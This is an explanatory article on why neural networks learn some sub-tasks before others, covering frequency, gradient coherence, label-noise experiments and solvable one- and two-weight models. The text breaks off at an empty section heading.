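# The order in which neural networks learn sub-tasks, and how far frequency explains it

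## What it means for a network to learn sub-tasks in an order

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Most training sets contain several kinds of case. For example, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its training text contains examples of spelling, grammar and the capitals of countries. A sub-task is any part of the training task that a researcher can score separately. Networks seldom master all their sub-tasks at the same time, and they often learn the most common ones first. The usual explanation is that each training step adds up the contributions of many examples, so common cases change the weights more than rare ones. Understanding the order could help researchers forecast which abilities will appear first, and the order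 also affects which cases a model still gets wrong when training stops.

Networks learn sub-tasks in an order that is fairly stable from one run to the next. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that different networks, even ones with different architectures, learn the examples in common image benchmarks in a similar order, although this agreement disappears on some synthetic data sets they built. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked language models' errors on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that models trained with different random seeds learned the same token at about the same stage. Something in the data therefore helps to set the order, and frequency is the obvious candidate.

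### Loss, gradients and the mixture

Take a training set of 1,000 examples, 900 of kind A and 100 of kind B. This is a mixture, a training set in which several sub-tasks occur together in fixed shares. The share of examples that exercise a sub-task is its frequency, written p, so p is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. (The word has a second, unrelated sense in this literature. The "Frequency Principle", which *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reviews, is the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying components of a target function before the rapidly varying ones. It concerns the shape of the function and has nothing to do with how often a case occurs.)

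The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is, and the training loss is the average over all examples. In the running example the average splits into two parts:

L = 0.9 × L(A) + 0.1 × L(B)

Here L(A) is the average loss on the A cases alone, and L(B) is the average loss on the B cases. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the total loss is the sum of each task's frequency times its own loss. The total can mislead. Suppose A makes up 90% of the cases, both losses start at 1.0, and training brings L(A) down to 0.1 while L(B) stays where it was. The total falls from 1.0 to 0.19, so the network seems to have nearly finished learning, even though it has learned nothing about B.

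Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights. At each step, it computes how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. These slopes make up the gradient, and the procedure moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The same calculation on a single example gives a per-example gradient, which determines the direction and size of the weight change that would lower the loss on that example. For a simple linear model, Theodosis, in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, writes this change as the input multiplied by the model's error on that example and by a small constant. An example the model already gets right has zero error, so it contributes no change.

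Because the loss is an average, its gradient is 0.9 times the mean gradient of the A cases plus 0.1 times the mean gradient of the B cases. If the two means are equally long, A contributes nine times as much as B to each weight update. The length of each mean depends on gradient coherence, the degree to which the per-example gradients in a group point the same way. As the errors on A shrink, so do A's gradients, and B's contribution makes up more of each update. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2022) describes the same sequence for classifiers, which learn the rare class only once the gradient of the common class has become small enough.

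In practice, each step usually uses a batch, which is a small random sample of the training set. With batches of ten, about 35% of the batches in the running example contain no B cases, so A cases alone determine how the weights change in those steps. Francazi and colleagues show that small batches also make the direction of the rare class's gradient noisier, so its push on the weights is less reliable as well as weaker.

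### Measuring acquisition time

To establish an order, a researcher saves copies of the network during training (checkpoints), scores each sub-task at every checkpoint, and picks a threshold score. A sub-task's acquisition time is the training step at which its score first passes that threshold. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this on publicly released language models for 91 small tasks, from copying a string to multi-step arithmetic. The study had roughly one checkpoint for every 20 billion tokens of training text, so two tasks that a model learned within the same interval count as tied.

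The choice of threshold can reverse the measured order. In the invented figures below, the columns headed with step numbers give each sub-task's accuracy at that step. The absolute threshold is 60% accuracy for both sub-tasks, and the relative threshold is 80% of each sub-task's final accuracy.

| Sub-task | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 (end) | Step at which it passes 60% | Step at which it passes 80% of its final score |
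|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 65% | 75% | 90% | 98% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 55% | 58% | 61% | 62% | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The network learned A first according to the absolute threshold but B first according to the relative threshold, because its performance on B soon came close to a low maximum. The absolute threshold marks when the network becomes competent at a sub-task, while the relative threshold marks when most of its improvement is over.

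Liu and colleagues compared the learning orders of 36 pairs of models by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.86 when a sub-task counted as learned at 50% accuracy, and 0.79 when it required 80% accuracy over three consecutive checkpoints. It fell to about 0.5 with relative thresholds, which are set as a fraction of each model's own best accuracy. The researchers suspect that a weak model reaches this fraction early, even if it can't do the task well.

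Relative thresholds are still useful when sub-tasks have different ceilings. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, needed one because some words remain hard to predict however good the model becomes. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct word, and counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest the model reached for that word. They recorded the times on a logarithmic scale, so the gap between steps 1,000 and 2,000 equals the gap between 10,000 and 20,000.

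A network's score can also pass a threshold and later drop back below it. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition for facts, counting a fact as learned at the first checkpoint after which the model's preference for the correct answer stays above a fixed level.

A network's score on one sub-task can also mislead when the sub-tasks are the classes it has to tell apart. If A stands for photographs of cats and B for photographs of dogs, a network that answers "cat" to everything scores 100% on A and 0% on B, so it passes any threshold on A without having learned anything about cats. Networks go through such a phase early in training. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) derives it exactly for a linear network trained on classes of unequal size, whose early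 predictions lean heavily towards the larger class. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% in the first passes through the data and recovered later. A fair measurement therefore compares the network with the best guess that ignores the input. Huang and colleagues do this in their synthetic experiments by dividing the loss on each task by the loss of a predictor that always outputs the mean.

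### Late learning and failure to learn

A sub-task has an acquisition time only if the network passes the threshold before training stops. Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. This convention is sensible for ranking, but it treats never learning a task as learning it later, and the two can have different causes.

Sometimes a network that seems unable to learn a sub-task is only learning it slowly. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on the majority group of a data set until it settled, then continued on the full data, of which the minority made up about 3%. The network took another 469 passes through the data, on average, to settle again. Its weights moved by only about 0.6% of their overall length during those passes, because the gradients near the majority-only solution are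 tiny. The researchers say training normally lasts a few hundred passes, so an experimenter could easily have stopped too early and concluded that the network had failed to learn the minority group.

In other cases more training does not help. Huang and colleagues analyse a miniature network trained on one task with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the same shares as in the running example. With a single neuron, the common-task updates that follow each rare-task update undo it, and the neuron ends up fitting the common task. If the network has two neurons, each specialises in one task and the network learns both. Since the frequencies are the same in both cases, only the network's size determines whether it learns the rare task late or never.

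Gradient descent can also fail to learn a sub-task no matter how often it appears in the training data. Theodosis gives the example of parity, in which the network must determine whether a hidden subset of a long string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Small networks that compute the answer exist, and linear algebra can recover the hidden subset from a modest number of samples. But the gradient carries almost no information about which subset is correct, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the length of the string, even if every training example is a parity problem.

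### A weak and a strong form of the frequency explanation

The weak form of the frequency explanation holds that networks tend to learn frequent sub-tasks first. A few exceptions would not refute it, but it would fail if acquisition time did not fall as frequency rose over a wide range of mixtures. A controlled experiment would give more direct evidence against it if raising the share of B from 10% to 50%, without changing the B cases themselves, did not make the network learn them any sooner.

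The strong form of the claim is that frequency alone determines the order, so the sub-tasks' frequencies are enough to predict it. This implies that swapping the frequencies of two sub-tasks swaps their places in the order. One reproducible case of a network learning the rarer of two sub-tasks first would refute the claim, as would a pair of equally frequent sub-tasks that the network reliably learns at different times.

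Some results come close to the strong form. Chang and Bergen found that in each of four language models, the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in acquisition time among 611 words. But predicting one word is much like predicting another, so these sub-tasks differ less in other respects than most do. When Huang and colleagues let their synthetic tasks differ in complexity as well as frequency, frequency alone no longer predicted the order. As they widened the network, it learned some components of a rare task before some components of more common ones. This evidence is indirect because it compares network sizes rather than training steps, but they conclude more generally that a network may learn a common task after a rarer one if the common task is more complex.

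### What usually accompanies frequency

Outside a controlled experiment, frequency seldom varies by itself. In Chang and Bergen's list, frequent words tended to be shorter (a correlation of −0.49) and less concrete in meaning (−0.64), so Chang and Bergen had to separate these influences statistically. Frequency can also be hard to count. Huang and colleagues point out that one task may occur in ordinary text in many surface forms, so they inserted artificial tasks at known rates. The effects of four properties in particular can be mistaken for an effect of frequency.

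A network may also learn the A cases first because they are easier, even if they make up only half of the mixture. Theodosis reviews evidence that networks learn simple predictive features first, including the finding that a classifier limited to a straight boundary can account for all of a network's performance early in training. Difficulty and frequency are hard to separate in the addition task, where the rare cases are also the hard ones.

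Variety within a sub-task can also affect when a network appears to learn it. A fact that occurs often in ordinary text probably also occurs in many different phrasings. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small networks on 100 artificial facts, placing each fact in one to nine of ten sentence templates. With more templates, networks took longer to learn to recall facts in familiar templates. With too few, some networks never learned to recall a fact in an unfamiliar template, however long training lasted. Variety can therefore make a frequent sub-task seem to be learned more slowly or more quickly than its frequency would suggest, depending on whether the test uses familiar or new contexts.

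Dependence on other sub-tasks is harder to separate from frequency. A composite sub-task is one whose solution uses the results of others, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. Every example of the composite also exercises its components, so a component is always at least as frequent as the composite, and dependence and frequency both predict that the network learns the component first. Liu and colleagues found this order in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 the network learned the composite before one of its components, and in three before both. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, argue from the learning curves of five language-model runs that some abilities can be learned only after others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) separates the two explanations with an experiment. Networks learned a composite parity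 task much faster when the training data also contained its components than when they trained on the composite alone, even though adding the components lowered the composite's share of the data.

The last property is signal strength, the amount of loss that a sub-task's pattern can remove per example. It differs from difficulty because a pattern can be hard to find and still remove a lot of loss once found. An informal forum post, *Rambling about Forecasting the order in which functions are learned by NN*, adds that only the gain over whatever crude rule already works is relevant. Huang and colleagues multiply frequency by signal strength and call the product utility. Suppose learning A's pattern removes 0.05 of loss from each A case, and learning B's removes 1.0 from each B case. The utilities are then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for A and 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 for B, so learning B reduces total loss more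 than twice as much, although B is nine times rarer.

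## The argument from gradients: why shared directions are learned first

Utility measures how much total loss a network could remove by learning a sub-task, but it does not explain how gradient descent leads the network to learn one sub-task before another. Gradient descent uses no count of how often each sub-task occurs, so frequency can affect the order of learning only through the average of the per-example gradients.

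### How one update changes the loss on one example

Take a training set of m examples and write g_i for the gradient of example i. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

change in weights = −η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_m) / m

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. This step also changes the loss on every individual example. If the step is small, the loss on example j changes by roughly the dot product of g_j with the change in the weights. The dot product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive if the lists, drawn as arrows, point broadly the same way, zero if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative if they oppose each other. Inserting the weight change gives

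change in loss on j ≈ −η × [average over all examples i of g_i · g_j]

The loss on j therefore falls quickly if its gradient agrees, on average, with the gradients of the whole training set. Some researchers call the dot product of two examples' gradients their stiffness, and *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) treats a positive value as evidence that the network has learned features the examples share. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it ignores the loss's curvature over the step. With small batches, it describes the average effect of a step.

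Grouping the examples by sub-task brings in frequency. If the training set contains only kinds A and B, the average splits in two:

rate for j = p(A) × [average of g_i · g_j over the A examples] + p(B) × [average of g_i · g_j over the B examples]

Each frequency multiplies an average dot product between gradients, so a high frequency does little to speed up learning of a sub-task if the dot products between its own examples' gradients are close to zero.

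Suppose there are 100 examples, 90 of kind A and 10 of kind B, and every gradient has length 1. Suppose also that every A gradient is orthogonal to every B gradient, so updates for one kind neither help nor harm the other. If all the A gradients are identical, each has a dot product of 1 with the 90 A gradients and 0 with the B gradients, so the loss on each A example falls at a rate of 90/100 = 0.9, in units of η. If the B gradients are also identical, the loss on each B example falls at a rate of 10/100 = 0.1. The common kind improves nine times faster, as the frequency explanation predicts.

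If the A gradients are instead orthogonal to one another, with the same frequencies and lengths as before, each A example requires a weight change that helps no other example. Its gradient has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other 99, so the example improves at a rate of only 1/100 = 0.01. The B examples still improve at 0.1, ten times as fast, even though there are nine times as many A examples.

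The network can learn the rare kind, B, before A even when the A gradients partly agree. If the gradients of any two different A examples have a dot product of c, each A example improves at a rate of (1 + 89c)/100. This equals B's rate of 0.1 when c is about 0.1, and the network learns B first when c is smaller. The table adds two more cases with the same frequencies.

| Gradients | Rate for each A example | Rate for each B example |
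|---|---|---|
| A identical, B identical, A and B orthogonal | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A mutually orthogonal, B identical, A and B orthogonal | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| A identical, B identical and three times as long, A and B orthogonal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A identical, B identical, dot product of −0.2 between A and B | 0.88 | −0.08 |

Tripling the length of the B gradients multiplies their dot products with each other by nine, which exactly cancels the difference in frequency. Larger errors on the B examples could make their gradients this long. When the A and B gradients oppose each other, the loss on B rises, because the updates for A undo more progress on B than the few B examples make. This interference barely slows A, because B examples are rare.

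Frequency, then, works through coherence. Many examples give a sub-task a strong push only if they push in a shared direction.

### The Coherent Gradients hypothesis

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, used this reinforcement to explain generalisation (doing well on examples outside the training set) rather than the order of learning. Networks are often large enough to memorise a training set whose labels are random. They could memorise real data too, yet they usually learn something that carries over to new examples. Chatterjee argues that similar examples have similar gradients, which add up in the overall gradient, so the weights change most in directions that help many examples at once. If the data contain no such directions, the network fits its examples case by case.

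A thought experiment in the paper uses two examples, a and b. The network can improve its answer on each example in two equally good ways, one that helps only that example and one that helps both. Gradient descent adds the two examples' gradients, so the weights move twice as far in the shared direction as in either private direction. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives a version with four training examples, each with one input feature of its own and one feature common to all four. In the average gradient, the component for the common feature is four times as large as that for any private feature.

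Weight changes along directions that many training examples support should also help on examples the network has never seen, because those directions are stable. Removing one example from the training set hardly alters a direction that hundreds of others support, but it can eliminate a direction that depends on that example alone.

The theory also has a consequence for learning order. In *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020) proposed that a network first learns the examples that have the most in common with other examples, since most gradient steps help them. Chatterjee and Zielinski repeat the claim. Applying their explanation to sub-tasks of known frequency, rather than to individual examples, is an inference, and it needs the further assumption that examples of one sub-task have similar gradients. None of the three papers varied the frequency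 of a chosen sub-task to test this inference.

### Corrupted labels as a test

The hypothesis is hard to test directly because, under it, two examples are similar if their gradients are similar, and gradients change as the weights change. Chatterjee therefore made the examples less similar by corrupting their labels. The experiment used a network with a single hidden layer of 2,048 units and MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Chatterjee shuffled the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images and trained the network on each version in the same way. About one in ten shuffled labels is correct by chance, so 25% noise leaves about 77.5% of all labels correct.

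The network eventually fitted all five versions perfectly, but it took longer as the noise increased. In the mixed versions, it fitted the correctly labelled images faster than the corrupted ones. It also learned the correctly labelled images more slowly when there were fewer of them.

The version with 75% noise separates the effect of coherence from the effect of the number of examples. Only about 32.5% of its labels were correct, so corrupted images outnumbered correct ones by about two to one, yet the network still learned the correct ones faster. Chatterjee also estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in total loss, using the gradients of 400 sampled examples with respect to 600 of the weights. At 25% and 50% noise, the correctly labelled images contributed more at first and less once the network had fitted them. At 75% noise, the corrupted images contributed more throughout,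 which Chatterjee attributes to their number.

A large group can remove much of the total loss even when each of its members improves slowly. In the worked example with orthogonal A gradients, each B example improves ten times faster than each A example, but the 90 A examples together remove 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 units of loss per step, while the ten B examples remove 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. Chatterjee's direct evidence for this per-example difference is modest. Over the first ten steps at 75% noise, the average correct image contributed more than the average corrupted one, but Chatterjee calls the result "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

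Label noise is not an entirely clean test of frequency, because the corrupted images form a group only in the sense that the experimenter marked them as one. The pattern "images like this are threes" occurs thousands of times, while "this particular three is a seven" occurs once. If frequency means how often a pattern occurs, the network did learn the frequent pattern first. The experiment rules out only the cruder claim that the size of a category matters whether or not its members have anything in common.

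Correctly labelled threes train the network to call a mislabelled three a three, so they interfere with learning the wrong label, which already gets little reinforcement from other images. Interference also makes it unclear how much of the slower learning of correct images at high noise is due to their lower share, because the share of conflicting images rose at the same time.

Chatterjee's other experiment changed the training procedure. For each weight, it clipped the most extreme of the 100 per-example gradient values in a batch, up to eight at each end. This weakens changes that only one or two examples in the batch support, because those examples' gradient values are outliers. With at least two values clipped at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels, although ordinary training fits the corrupted labels too. With heavy clipping, accuracy climbed and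 then fell, partly because the altered steps no longer go in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

This is stronger evidence than the learning curves, because it intervenes on the proposed mechanism. It also implies that the same clipping could slow or prevent the learning of a valid sub-task that appears only once or twice in a batch of 100, since that sub-task could look like an outlier too.

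### A measure of coherence

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2020), in *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All*, introduced a measure that researchers can follow during training. It builds on the ratio

α = (squared length of the mean gradient) / (mean of the squared gradient lengths)

α is 1 when all m gradients are identical and 1/m when they are all orthogonal. Multiplying α by m gives m-coherence, which is 1 for orthogonal gradients and m for identical ones. m-coherence is roughly the number of examples that a small step along one example's gradient helps on average, counting that example. Computing it takes time proportional to m, whereas comparing every pair of examples takes time proportional to m².

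In the worked example, m-coherence is 82 when both kinds have identical gradients and 1.9 when the A gradients are mutually orthogonal. The value of 1.9 looks like a training set with almost nothing in common, and it hides the ten B examples that agree perfectly. To predict an order, a researcher has to compute α within each sub-task. If the gradients of different sub-tasks are orthogonal, the derivation then reduces to

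rate for a sub-task = p × α × (mean squared gradient length)

For A, this product is 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 when the gradients are identical and 0.9 × 1/90 × 1 = 0.01 when they are orthogonal. Frequency is one of three factors, and a difference in either of the other two can outweigh it.

Researchers disagree about whether to group examples when measuring how well their gradients align. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) criticises gradient diversity, a measure closely related to m-coherence, for treating all pairs of examples equally regardless of class, and it measures alignment within each class instead. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that class-based measures do not extend naturally to tasks without a small set of classes, such as generating text. Their objection is fair for a general theory of generalisation, but a question about the order of sub-tasks already assumes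 that the examples are grouped.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) measured m-coherence on samples of 50,000 images while training ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs. On real images the value started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes through the data, and returned to about 1 by the end. It stayed around 20 while most of the drop in loss occurred. When they replaced the images with random pixels, it usually stayed below 5. Even the peak of 40 out of 50,000 is an α of only 0.0008, so the gradients of real photographs are nearly orthogonal too. The agreement between any two examples is tiny, but it adds up over a large training set.

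These figures correct earlier ones. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network according to the other examples in the batch, so the gradient of a single example is not well defined. The 2020 work used running averages of the scaling factors to avoid this problem. Chatterjee and Zielinski later found that the averages lagged behind when the loss changed quickly, and that this greatly inflated the measured coherence. Their newer method calculates coherence from the gradients of whole batches.

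High coherence can appear even when there is nothing general to learn. Chatterjee and Zielinski also trained AlexNet, an older image network, on random pixels, and its m-coherence reached 40. The peak on real images was more than twice as high and came earlier, but the result still conflicts with the expectation that a network fits random examples one by one. Measuring each layer separately partly explained this. In the first layer, the gradients for random images were almost orthogonal, as the theory predicts for memorisation. The last layers had high coherence, probably because the first layer had already memorised the examples and the later layers could treat them all alike. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the whole-network figure "a blunt instrument", and a forecast of learning order based only on that figure would also miss these differences between layers.

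### Easy and hard photographs

MNIST is a simple data set, and Chatterjee's networks were small. Zielinski and colleagues repeated the label-noise experiment on ImageNet with three larger image networks and found the same pattern. The networks learned photographs with correct labels before those with corrupted labels, and they learned more slowly as the noise increased.

They also found that the corrupted photographs took longer to learn when there were more of them. The researchers suspected that features learned from correct examples help the network memorise the corrupted ones. To check, they trained a network on the real labels and then on completely random ones. It reached 90% accuracy on the random labels after 62 passes through the data, while a network that started from random weights needed 81. Progress on one group can therefore speed up learning on another group later, even if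 their gradients have little in common at the start.

Clipping individual gradients took too much computation at this scale, so the team used medians. Their procedure splits a batch into three groups, computes the mean gradient of each, and takes the middle of the three values for each weight. The median discards a component that comes from one unusual example, because it appears in only one group, and keeps components that most examples share, because they appear in all three. A version that needs less computation takes the median over the current batch and the two before it. With half the labels randomised, a network trained this way learned the correctly labelled photographs well but not the corrupted ones. The effect disappeared when the median was replaced with an average, so using several batches was not responsible.

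The team then compared photographs that had kept their original labels. They trained eight networks from different starting weights, stopped each at 50% training accuracy, and counted how many had misclassified each photograph. Ordinary training eventually fits the whole training set, but under the median procedure the final network correctly classified 99% of the photographs that none of the eight had misclassified and only 61% of those that all eight had. Late-learned photographs therefore depend more on directions that few other examples support. The researchers conclude that networks generalise because "common patterns are found first", not because gradient descent prefers simple patterns, though they concede that common patterns are usually simple too.

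Chatterjee and Zielinski built two training sets of 500,000 photographs each, one of photographs that networks reliably learn early and one of photographs that they learn late. A ResNet-50 trained on the early set had higher gradient coherence and learned faster. Because the sets were the same size, this is evidence against the strong form of the frequency explanation, if frequency means the number of examples in a group. But the researchers selected the photographs by how early networks learn them, so the experiment cannot show why some are easier to learn.

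To test whether the easy photographs are simpler in themselves, the researchers trained AlexNet on one photograph at a time. It needed an average of 43.1 steps for an easy photograph and 40.8 for a hard one, a difference that is not statistically significant. They infer that difficulty comes only from an example's relation to the rest of the training set. The test is too weak to support such a broad conclusion. A network that sees only one photograph can fit it by giving the same answer to every input, without learning anything about the photograph's content. The test therefore would not detect whether a sub-task has a rule that is hard to find.

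A network trained only on hard photographs got 17% of new easy ones right, while one trained on easy photographs got 71%. The hard set evidently lacks patterns that the easy photographs share. This result does count against one account based on simplicity, in which networks begin with simple boundaries between classes and refine them later. If that were so, the hard photographs would lie near the final boundary, and a network trained on them should also classify the easy ones well.

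### From one step to a whole training run

The derivation covers a single small step, but acquisition time depends on thousands of steps, and coherence changes along the way. In the first few steps, coherence can be extremely high even for random data, because poor starting weights need the same correction for every example. After that, it usually rises from a low value to a peak and then falls. It falls because examples the network has fitted have gradients near zero, and adding zero gradients to a sample lowers α in proportion. Chatterjee and Zielinski find the rise harder to explain.

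Depth is one cause of the rise. In their four-example model with a single layer of weights, the component for the common feature stays four times as large as each private one throughout training. With a second layer, a feature's influence is the product of two weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The common feature's advantage then grows exponentially instead of staying at four to one. If sub-tasks behave like these features, a small early advantage in frequency or coherence could become a large gap in acquisition time.

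Starting weights can work against this advantage. In a related model with two hidden neurons, only one neuron receives the common feature. That neuron still overtook the other when the other's outgoing weight started ten or twenty times as large. When the other's starting weight was large enough, the neuron with the common feature did not overtake it, and the network memorised its examples. What the network learns therefore depends on its starting weights as well as its data.

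Interference also varies over time. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, trained small networks on artificial data with two classes of 15 clusters each. Some examples were so noisy that they resembled the opposite class more than their own. The loss on these difficult examples rose during the first iterations, which Carbonnelle takes as a sign that their gradients opposed those of the easy examples. This is the negative rate in the last row of the table. By about the sixth iteration, the loss on the easy examples had fallen so far that the difficult ones contributed as much to the total loss, which increased their influence on the updates.

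Even very weak agreement between gradients can matter if it persists. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) trained a student network to imitate auxiliary outputs of a teacher network, and the student picked up some ability to classify handwritten digits as a side effect. The cosine between the imitation gradient and the digit-classification gradient, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for orthogonal directions, averaged only 0.0075 over training. But it was positive on 78% of the steps, and the student reached an average accuracy of 55%, where guessing would give about 10%. At any single step, the alignment would probably have looked like noise. The experiment concerns two training objectives instead of two sub-tasks in a mixture, so it is evidence that small effects accumulate but provides little evidence about frequency.

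The argument also risks being circular. To first order, the examples whose loss falls fastest are those whose gradients have the largest average dot product with the gradients of the other examples. Measuring alignment during training and finding that fast-learned examples are well aligned therefore comes close to restating the order. To explain the order, a researcher would have to predict the alignment from something known before training. The clipping and median experiments partly avoid this problem because they remove weakly supported directions and change what the network learns. They show that shared directions matter, but not how to calculate from the training data alone which sub-tasks will share them.

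### Tests since 2025

Chatterjee and Zielinski studied only image data and listed language, speech and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as open cases. Later work has begun to cover these cases, though most of it addresses questions other than learning order. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) treats memorisation as fitting nearly orthogonal directions, in line with the original theory, and leaves memorisation of long sequences in language models to future work. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) compares the effects of coherent displacements with those of random ones of the same size, and takes the difference as evidence that alignment matters as well as size.

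*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) gives each of an image classifier's training examples an alignment score throughout training. High scores tend to go to examples with general features early in training and to examples with more specific but still common features later. This fits with networks learning widely shared patterns before narrowly shared ones. Negative scores probably mark outliers, rare examples and mislabelled ones. Because a rare but valid example and a mislabelled one can both oppose the general direction of training, a negative score alone does not identify a sub-task that the network will learn later.

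It is not obvious what counts as a shared direction in a language model. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) rewrites questions from existing benchmarks in different answer formats, producing 35 data sets, so that two sets can differ only in task or only in format. To compare two sets, it computes gradients for 64 examples from each and averages the cosines over all pairs that take one example from each set. It then corrects for noise by dividing this average by the square root of the product of the two sets' internal coherences. In an invented case, two sets with an average cosine of 0.02 look almost unrelated, but if their internal coherences are 0.04 and 0.09, the corrected alignment is 0.02/0.06, or about 0.33.

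Such measurements affect how to count frequency. Suppose that two sub-tasks each make up 1% of a language model's training examples, and that one of them shares its answer format with another 20% of the examples. If a shared format aligns gradients, training on those examples also helps the model learn that sub-task, at least how to present an answer. The sub-task's 1% share would then understate how much training contributes to it, and the model could learn the two sub-tasks at very different times despite their equal shares.

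## Solvable models: how learning time depends on frequency

The agreement between gradients changes throughout training, so the gradient argument cannot be used to predict when a real network will learn a given sub-task. Simplified models fix this agreement from the start. They assume that all examples of one sub-task push the same weights in the same direction, and that examples of different sub-tasks push different weights. The equations of gradient descent can then be solved exactly, which gives a formula for learning time that includes the sub-task's frequency p. Frequency alone determines the learning order in models with one layer of weights, but not in models with two.

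### One weight per sub-task

Suppose each sub-task has a single weight w of its own, and the network solves the sub-task when w equals a target s. Let the loss on one case be half the squared error, ½(s − w)². Since the sub-task makes up a share p of the examples, it adds p × ½(s − w)² to the total loss, and gradient descent with small steps changes the weight at the rate

dw/dt = p(s − w)

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If w starts at zero, the solution is w = s(1 − e^(−pt)), so the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−pt). It halves after a time of ln 2/p, which is 0.77 for p = 0.9 and 6.9 for p = 0.1. The common sub-task is learned nine times as fast, but both are learned from the beginning. Both weights move fastest at the start, and when the common sub-task is half learned, the rare one is 7% learned.

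The target s does not affect the halving time. A larger target produces a larger gradient, but the weight also has further to move, and the two effects cancel. The strong form of the frequency explanation is therefore true in this model if a sub-task counts as learned at a fixed fraction of its final value. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) gives the same result for a matrix of weights, whose error decays as e^(−Cτ), where τ is training time and C is the correlation matrix of the inputs. If each sub-task activates its own input, the diagonal entries of C are the sub-tasks' frequencies.

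### Two weights in a row

Now let the signal pass through two weights, u and then v, so that the network's output depends on their product a = uv. As in Chatterjee and Zielinski's two-layer example, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight:

du/dt = p v(s − uv)  and  dv/dt = p u(s − uv)

If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, so u² = v² = a. By the product rule, a then changes at the rate u × dv/dt + v × du/dt = p(u² + v²)(s − a), which simplifies to

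da/dt = 2pa(s − a)

The factor a on the right makes the difference. While a is close to zero, it barely grows, even though the error is at its largest. Growth speeds up as a rises and slows down again as a approaches s, which produces an S-shaped curve. To solve the equation, divide both sides by a(s − a) and integrate. With a0 as the starting value, the result is

a/(s − a) = [a0/(s − a0)] × e^(2pst)

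When a reaches half its target, the left side equals 1. Taking logarithms gives the time at which this happens:

t(half) = ln(s/a0 − 1)/(2ps)

The table compares the two models, with a0 = 0.01 in the two-weight model.

| Frequency p | Target s | Half learned with one weight | Half learned with two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.9 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
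| 0.1 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

With equal targets, the common sub-task is still learned nine times faster, but now the rare one barely improves at first. At time 2.6, when the common sub-task is half learned, the rare one has only grown from 0.01 to 0.017. The common one passes 90% at 3.8, and the rare one does not reach 10% until about 12. The total loss plateaus between those times.

In the last row, the rare sub-task is learned first, at 1.9 against 2.6, although it is nine times less frequent. Within the model, this is a counterexample to the strong form of the frequency explanation. But reversing the order takes a large difference in signal. Under squared error, learning a pattern with a target of 20 removes 400 times as much loss per case as learning one with a target of 1. At a target of 9, the product ps is equal for the two sub-tasks, but the rare one is still learned later because its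 a has to grow from 0.01 to 4.5 instead of to 0.5. The order switches at a target of about 14. With smaller starting values, the switch moves closer to 9 because the logarithm differs less between the two sub-tasks.

The starting value affects the waiting time much less than frequency does, because it appears only inside the logarithm. Halving p doubles the waiting time, while making a0 ten times smaller adds only a fixed amount. A rare sub-task with a target of 1 would have to start at about 0.38 to be half learned as early as the common one.

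### Deep linear networks

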